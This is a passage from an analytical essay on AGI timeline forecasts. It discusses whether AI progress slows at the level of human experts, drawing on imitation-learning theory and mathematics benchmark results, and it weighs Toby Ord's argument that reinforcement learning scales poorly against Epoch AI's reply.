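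These failures rule out a plateau on the schedule Ge and colleagues fitted, but a later plateau remains possible. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They leave open whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which a forecaster has to decide to choose between the cases.

### What the best-known forecasts assume

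The AI Futures Project makes the most detailed forecasts. Its original model predicted when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Davidson's takeoff model, it measures progress in effective compute, so a gain from imitation counts the same as an equal gain from experience. The forecasters can allow for a data shortage by assuming slower progress or by adjusting the final answer, but the forecast has no separate scenario in which language models stall.

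Kokotajlo and his colleagues originally used time horizons to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The choice of horizon is a matter of judgement. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. This measure is closer to real work, but it still covers only coding.

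The group expected some slowing as the growth of training compute and research staff fell off. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, later revised to 75%. The group's forecast then moved sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been around 2030. Zvi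 himself puts the chance of one in 2027 below 50%.

The forecast changed mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly due to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.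 Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The question about general AI requires skills outside the usual definition of AGI, including assembling a model car. The question about weakly general AI includes a direct test of learning from experience, since the system has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A delay on that question could mean that AI systems learn slowly from experience, or just that developers have little interest in training a general system to play an old video game.

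| Forecast | What has to arrive | Central estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | Arrives before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | Arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
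| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | None |

None of these headline figures separates the cases. Individual FRI panelists or Metaculus users may have thought carefully about whether language models will stall, but a median doesn't show their reasoning.

A near date limits how much weight a forecaster can consistently put on case C. Suppose that nobody could find a new paradigm and scale it up before 2028. Someone who gives a 50% chance of automating all white-collar work by then can put at most 50% on case C. If they also think that current and known methods have only a 70% chance of getting there in time, they can put no more than about 29% on case C, since 0.71 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50. These limits apply unless they expect AI researchers to find and scale up the new method within months. FRI's 40% chance by 2050 imposes almost no limit. Someone certain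 of case C could give that forecast because they expect the search for a new method to take decades, and someone certain of case A because they expect current methods to improve slowly.

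## Does progress slow once AI has caught up with human experts?

A slowdown at expert level would hardly change forecasts of when AGI arrives, since AGI only has to match skilled humans. It would change forecasts of takeoff much more, because takeoff happens entirely above that level.

### Why catching up should be easier

While AI is behind human experts, its developers can use what the experts have produced. To teach a model to prove theorems, they can collect finished proofs, textbooks that explain the methods, and exam questions with answers for scoring its attempts. They also know that these problems have solutions. For an open problem, nobody knows the answer, which method will work, or whether a solution exists, and experts may need months to check a proposed solution.

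Some researchers argue that models trained to imitate human output naturally scale to roughly human level. A next-word predictor gets its best possible score by writing exactly as people write. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came closer to that target, but they think it would be a mistake to extend the trend to abilities far beyond any human's, because the target is human. In their view, going much further takes something extra, such as RL or training a model on the conclusions it reaches after long reflection.

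This argument applies to abilities that a model copies from text, such as knowledge of the law, but not to abilities that come from the training process, such as how well the network picks up patterns. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports a measurement copies a number from an instrument, but a model that predicts the number has to work out the result of the experiment. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore contain knowledge that no human has, though real models are far from perfect prediction.

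### How an imitator can beat the people it copies

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, built a simple mathematical model of this question. Each question has a list of attributes, q₁ to qₚ, which are each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them:

answer = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₚqₚ

People observe the correct answers to some questions and use them to estimate the weights. The computer learns only from what people write down. If one person records every observation, and the computer starts with the same assumptions, it will answer every question as that person would. It will do worse on average if the person leaves some observations out. Cunningham finds five ways the computer can do better than people.

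One way a model trained on human answers can outperform the people who gave them is by averaging out their errors. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 90, 104 and 112. The average of their answers is 102, which is closer than any of the three. A model gets this benefit if it gives the average answer, but not if it picks one of the three at random, in which case it will be off by 8.7 on average.

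Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If people's independent errors have typical size σ and they all share a bias b, the average of n answers has typical error √(b² + σ²/n). With σ = 10 and b = 5, one person is typically off by 11.2 and the average of 100 people by 5.1, and adding a million more people only brings the error down to 5.

Specialisation helps a model trained on human text because people mostly write about what they know. A model that predicts the usual answer to each question will answer like a hydrologist on water and like an entomologist on insects. It can therefore beat any single person across all subjects, but it only matches the specialists in each one. It does worse on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the least informed people write the most.

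Interpolation means combining what different people know, and it can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Suppose one farmer has seen a field yield 15 tonnes with fertiliser and irrigation, and 9 tonnes with irrigation alone. Another has seen the same 15 tonnes with both, and 11 tonnes with fertiliser alone. Neither farmer can work out the yield without fertiliser or irrigation. If the two effects add up, a computer trained on both farmers' records can calculate it as 9 + 11 − 15 = 5 tonnes. The farm is invented, but the calculation is the same as in Cunningham's example with two people and three weights.

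The computer may also have better priors, meaning assumptions about what patterns are likely. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. If it were asked where Venus will be in June, it might still give the astronomers' answer, because it is imitating an expert. But if it were continuing a record of observations from June, it might give the correct position. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

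The fifth mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which lets people recognise good work they couldn't produce. A computer trained to predict their ratings can search for the work they would rate highest. In one experiment, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way over human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have been aiming at something slightly different.

The gains from averaging and specialisation stop at roughly the level of a panel of the best experts, where each question goes to the right expert. The other three mechanisms can go further. Interpolation stops helping when no useful combinations of recorded knowledge remain, and a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Better priors can keep helping as long as the records contain patterns that people have missed. Searching for highly rated work stops helping when it starts to find things that people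 rate wrongly, which is the limit Silver and Sutton emphasise.

So learning by imitation doesn't necessarily cap an AI at the level of its human data. Cunningham's model gives some reason to expect slower progress beyond expert level, because the two easiest sources of improvement end there, but it can't be used to predict how large the remaining gains are or how fast they come. It also covers only single questions, whereas in a long task, an imitator's small mistakes can lead it into situations that no human demonstrated, where it makes bigger mistakes.

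Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman imitators in 2023, but many of the available tests couldn't have detected them. If the answer key consists of human judgements, a model loses points for correct answers that the judges missed. Scores on such a test will level off near human performance even if the model keeps improving.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level to the top of the human range at several tasks.

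| Task | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) | 2012–2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for AI to cross the human range in English draughts. These times show that the human range can be wide, but only progress after crossing it can show whether there was a slowdown. Chess has the best data. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs had a rating of around 800 in 1957 and 2902 in 2006, when they passed the highest human rating. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Ratings therefore rose by an average of 43 points a year up to the human record and 47 points a year beyond it. The 1957 rating is poorly sourced, but even a large error in it wouldn't imply a sharp slowdown.

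Go programs also kept improving. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and that a new version in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The StarCraft figure is less informative. The period it measures ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) cautions that this doesn't make AlphaStar the better player in general. The comparison also depends on how quickly the program is allowed to issue commands.

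Of the four, only ImageNet shows a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the best system's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, just below the 5.1% of the better of two trained humans. Progress continued more slowly until 2020. ImageNet is also the closest of the four to imitation, because the systems learned from images that people had labelled. However, an error rate of 4.5% can't fall by another ten points, and people also produced the answer key, so the test would have produced a slowdown however the systems learned.

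Chess and Go show that AI progress doesn't always slow at human level, but they are a weak guide to language models. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand and relied on faster computers to search more moves. The programs didn't get their skill by predicting human moves, so the method gave no particular reason for progress to slow at human level. The later Go programs learned by playing themselves, and the rules of the game determined who won. Language models get much of their ability from human work, and the argument for a slowdown is about what happens when that work runs out.

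### Known answers and open problems

Mathematics allows a more direct test because Epoch AI has measured the same models on problems with known answers and on problems nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI could solve problems designed to be solvable only by top experts.

Progress was just as quick on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, where the answers are known but not public. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Earlier apparent limits did not last long. Around the time of GPT-5, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*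 pooled many runs of many models and concluded that even with unlimited attempts, they would probably leave over 30% of the benchmark unsolved.

Epoch's other test consists of 68 open problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 unsolved problems. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 and that four other models solved none.

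The drop from 98% to 3% is weaker evidence of a slowdown at the human frontier than it looks, because the tests differ in other ways too. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the 68 open problems, often for decades, so these problems are probably much harder than ones whose authors have a solution. Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, which can be more work than finding them. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. And humans had solved none of the 68 by August 2026, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that AI was progressing more slowly than people.

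Spending more money helped a little. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four. Most problems were out of its reach at these budgets, and it made 172 attempts on them without finding a proof.

That changed within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by a single OpenAI release. These don't count as benchmark scores, because most of the solutions came from outside Epoch's fixed-budget runs. But a quarter of the problems, all chosen for their difficulty, were solved in less than three months.

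### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The model would then have completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation.

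About 42% of the main results (roughly 156) came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had independently confirmed the match by 10 October. The other results depend on ordinary review. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

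Mathematicians have only begun to work through the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share with Lean proofs was still about 42% at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

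Even if only the results checked in Lean hold up, one model will have produced more than a hundred new results in a single release. That is frontier expansion on a large scale, although the results vary in importance and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Mathematicians were already using AI widely before the release. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

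### Could AI run out of human ideas to build on?

Methods that humans have already developed may be enough to solve an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. This looks like Cunningham's interpolation, and it suggests a different version of the slowdown argument. AI might pass human experts without slowing down, complete their unfinished projects, and slow down only when it needs methods that nobody has started to develop.

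The best example is an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. A prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the theory sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

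The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. He sees nothing similar to build on for the mass gap, and guesses a solution is "pretty far off". If AI solved the mass gap soon, that would be good evidence that AI doesn't depend on unfinished human work.

Some newer results may already point that way. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently. The next day OpenAI published nine more papers, including one with a claimed exact limit on how fast large matrices can be multiplied. According to Root.cz, several of the results use the same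 framework, based on the geometry of tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers). If mathematicians confirm that AI developed this framework, AI will have supplied a new general method as well as answers.

That is a big "if", because the results are less than a week old. Anthropic's proof passed three independent proof checkers, but Root.cz found no documented full review by human experts. A Lean proof can also be correct without supporting the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. It found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, although the study's leader thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

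By late November 2026, the record in mathematics showed AI catching up with human experts very quickly, with no clear slowdown afterward. This is evidence about hybrids, and only weak evidence about how far imitation alone could go. Case A and case B both predict rapid progress in mathematics, so a forecaster should use this evidence mainly to lower the probability of a general stall at expert level.

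### What "catch-up algorithmic progress" measures

Forecasters also use "catch-up" in the term "catch-up algorithmic progress", which means the fall in the training compute needed to match what an earlier AI system could do. The definition doesn't involve human experts, so the capability being matched may be far below or far above human level.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the pretraining compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The team's own analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute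 needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the results for different levels are combined. The paper's forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold in a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. But the best model doesn't necessarily improve as if its developer had 20 times more compute, because developers who repeat a capability have advantages that the leading developer lacks. They know that the capability is possible, can often copy published methods, and may be able to train on a stronger model's output. Using the 20-fold figure in a model like Davidson's, as the rate at which better algorithms increase effective compute at the frontier, will probably make the forecast takeoff too fast. The figure is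 more useful for estimating how soon other developers could afford to train their own AGI after the first one.

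## Can reinforcement learning be scaled far enough to replace human data?

In both cases A and B, developers keep improving language models partly by giving them more RL. How far that can go depends on how much computation each further gain takes. In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that the computation required was about to become prohibitive.

### How much computation RL needs

Ord's argument starts by comparing RL with inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Developers can improve a reasoning model's answers by training it longer with RL or by letting it think longer. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart for each, showing the model's score on AIME, a US mathematics contest for high-school students. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so equal distances multiplied the computation by equal amounts, and the points lay close to a straight line:

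score = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. Because the slope for RL is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by x is worth about as much as multiplying inference compute by √x.

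Later charts fit the rule. As OpenAI increased RL about 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had about ten times as much RL as o3, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference to match a hundredfold increase in training. By Ord's rule, matching those three tenfold increases in inference takes six in RL, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would need about 1,000,000 times more RL computation.

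### Why the early gains were cheap

RL initially took up a small share of training compute. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining.

The table shows how this changes as RL grows. Pretraining stays fixed at 1, and each row has ten times as much RL as the row above.

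| RL computation | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If the straight line continues, each row's tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement. But the first increase adds only 9% to total training compute, while the one that starts when RL and pretraining use equal compute multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. xAI had trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculated that it would need a million times as many to get a gain the size of one GPT generation from RL alone.

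The cost of RL may catch up with that of pretraining before its compute does, because RL uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, each FLOP of RL costs twice as much, so RL would cost as much as pretraining when it used half as many FLOP.

### One bit per attempt

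RL may need so much computation because it gives a model so little information to learn from. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord measures this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. During pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

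In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to finish a whole attempt before it gets any feedback. If its chance of success is p, the result contains

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.14 bits when it succeeds one time in fifty. An attempt by an early reasoning model could take 10,000 tokens, so the model received at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour or two might need a million tokens, which makes the gap about 3 million. The gap keeps growing as developers train models on longer tasks.

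But these numbers are only upper limits on what a model can learn, as Ord acknowledges. Developers can sometimes give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also much more useful than others. In pretraining, a model learns the exact wording of hastily written internet comments, while in RL it learns whether it succeeded at something its developers care about. RL has worked far better than a millionfold disadvantage would suggest.

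Ord's explanation is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining gives models their breadth. DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, for example, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects RL to keep improving the skills developers choose to train, but to produce fewer unplanned abilities like those users discovered in GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, scores in mathematics and coding will increasingly overstate progress towards AGI, as they would in case B.

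### How reliable is the estimate?

OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer that both covered a hundredfold range. A month later, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduced a version with relative numbers that confirmed this. The RL curves still come from only one company and one contest.

A percentage score is also an awkward measure of ability because it can't rise above 100%, so the straight line must eventually flatten. Its slope depends partly on how many problems are just within the model's reach. These limitations affect the comparison between RL and inference less, since Ord measured both on the same contest over similar ranges. But RL can make some tasks possible that a model couldn't do before, however long it thought, and for those tasks there is no exchange rate between RL and inference.

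The millionfold figure is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one because it combines two rough estimates. One of the studies behind the second estimate used board games. Small errors in the number of tenfold increases also change the result a lot. If RL needs 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, rather than twice as many, a GPT-sized gain takes about 32,000 times more RL instead of a million times more. If it needs the same number, the gain takes 1,000 times more.

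### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's estimate of RL's efficiency and his concern about the cost of inference. Ord argued that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. Developers pay for training once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch agrees with much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL. RL can also let a model do new tasks, but largely by helping it work through more steps, so those tasks are expensive to run too.

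Epoch first objects that the expense doesn't last. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and use better software and chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

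Epoch points out that this decline may slow. Models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and small models that imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in real use. Cheaper inference does more to make existing abilities affordable than to create new ones, so it answers Ord's worry about running costs better than his worry about progress at the frontier.

The second objection, that Ord's RL estimate depends on a few data points and old algorithms, matters more for timelines. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, and developers have probably found better algorithms and training tasks since. They have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new fields rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. Epoch cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which one RL method improved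 more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in computation as another, though it cautions that these experiments were much smaller than o1 or o3. If developers could double the improvement from each tenfold increase in computation at the frontier, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold, and the millionfold figure to 1,000-fold.

### What published scaling curves show

The experiments that Epoch cites used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

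R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held back from training, after C units of RL computation. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B is the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

Most changes to the training method affected how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, but some raised the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers and using a larger model also raised it, and the larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL computation. A ceiling therefore applies to one model, method and set of problems, and is weak evidence about the limits of RL in general.

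It is also hard to predict when gains from RL will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to two RL runs, and the two fits were often nearly identical over the measured range. When the researchers roughly doubled the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and coding began to level off. A straight line on a developer's chart is therefore weak evidence about the next tenfold increase in computation. This caution applies to Ord's pessimism as much as to the optimism of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which shows success rising in a straight line on a logarithmic scale of RL steps and concludes that the gains are predictable.

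None of these studies varied the amount of human data in pretraining, which would cost far too much with frontier models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did it with small chess models. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL to improve them on chess puzzles. This formula fitted the results:

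success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_RL is the amount of computation used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Models that predicted human games better before RL also solved more puzzles after it. The slope g was steeper for models that had seen more human games, so those models gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computation. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text.

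These results suggest that RL builds on human data more than it replaces it. A developer that cut back on pretraining would get less from its RL, and if human text runs out, RL will lose one source of faster improvement. But as total computation grew, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter chess model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Frontier models are far larger, so their best share could be much higher.

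The evidence on breadth mostly supports Ord. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 63 language models on mathematics. The models improved at unfamiliar mathematics problems but barely improved at coding or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same mathematics problems, and the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Meta reports steady gains on tasks Muse Spark hadn't seen in training, but does not say in its announcement how different those tasks were from the training tasks. Training on many fields at once, as large developers can afford to do, may also generalise better than training on mathematics alone.

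A shortage of practice problems may be less serious. Tan and colleagues used the same problems up to 25 times with no significant loss in performance, although using them 100 times caused overfitting, meaning the model did worse on new problems. Using problems 25 times helps only modestly if developers want to scale RL by factors of thousands.

### Does RL only sharpen what a model already knows?

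Researchers test the strong form of the human-data cap by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL. If RL only sharpens abilities learned from people, it should make correct answers more frequent but not let the model solve problems it could never have solved before.

Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. After RL, a model was more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than before when it had 1,024 attempts at each. But on a planning task that one model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. This doesn't prove that RL created new strategies, because it could have made very rare ones more common. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves that the model was already likely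 to play. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

For forecasting, whether an ability is new or was just extremely rare before RL matters less than how much compute RL needs to find it. A strategy that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts has little practical use until RL makes it common.

### How has Ord's forecast held up?

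In October 2025, Ord expected that another tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which further RL scaling would be expensive. In November he revised this to "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times. Capabilities have kept improving quickly since then. OpenAI's pretraining results have also started improving again, which counts against Ord's broader suggestion that developers might be losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence.

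The narrower forecast about RL is harder to judge. A company that was still using a tenth as much computation for RL as for pretraining in late 2025 could have increased its RL tenfold without doubling its total training computation. Ord allowed for a last jump of this kind, and it could account for much of the progress in 2026.

A company that already devoted half its training budget to RL had less room to scale it up. If its budget grew 2.5-fold in a year and it raised RL's share from 50% to 80%, it would have four times as much RL as before. By Ord's rule, that would improve performance only as much as doubling inference, which seems too little to explain a year in which the best time horizons grew several-fold. Such a company would have needed more efficient RL, better pretraining or much more inference.

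Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, built Composer 1.5 by increasing RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that the RL used more computation than the pretraining. Cursor evidently thought the extra RL was worth the money, but this doesn't show whether the next tenfold increase would be.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress came from RL, because the leading companies don't publish how they divide their training computation. A new model also usually has better pretraining, more RL and more time to think than the previous one, so the effects are hard to separate. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that major gains are coming from the growth of RL. They had been arguing since June 2025 that RL was the critical path, and their view is hard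 to check because the data is confidential.

Comparisons are more informative when the pretrained model stays the same. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which probably shared its base. RL improved the score slightly for answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times longer. That was true of first-generation reasoning models but may not be true of later ones. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during RL and found that, on some tests, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens.

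### What this means for timelines

In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) concludes that his result "lengthens timelines". By how much depends on how fast the effective amount of RL can grow once it is a large part of the budget. The table shows how long a GPT-sized gain from RL alone would take if computation grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth in new capacity. The second and third rows also include gains from better algorithms. A threefold improvement a year is about what an earlier study found for pretraining, and the tenfold rate is an optimistic assumption.

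| Improvement in RL efficiency | If the gain needs 1,000,000 times more RL | If it needs 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times a year | 7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 times a year | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |

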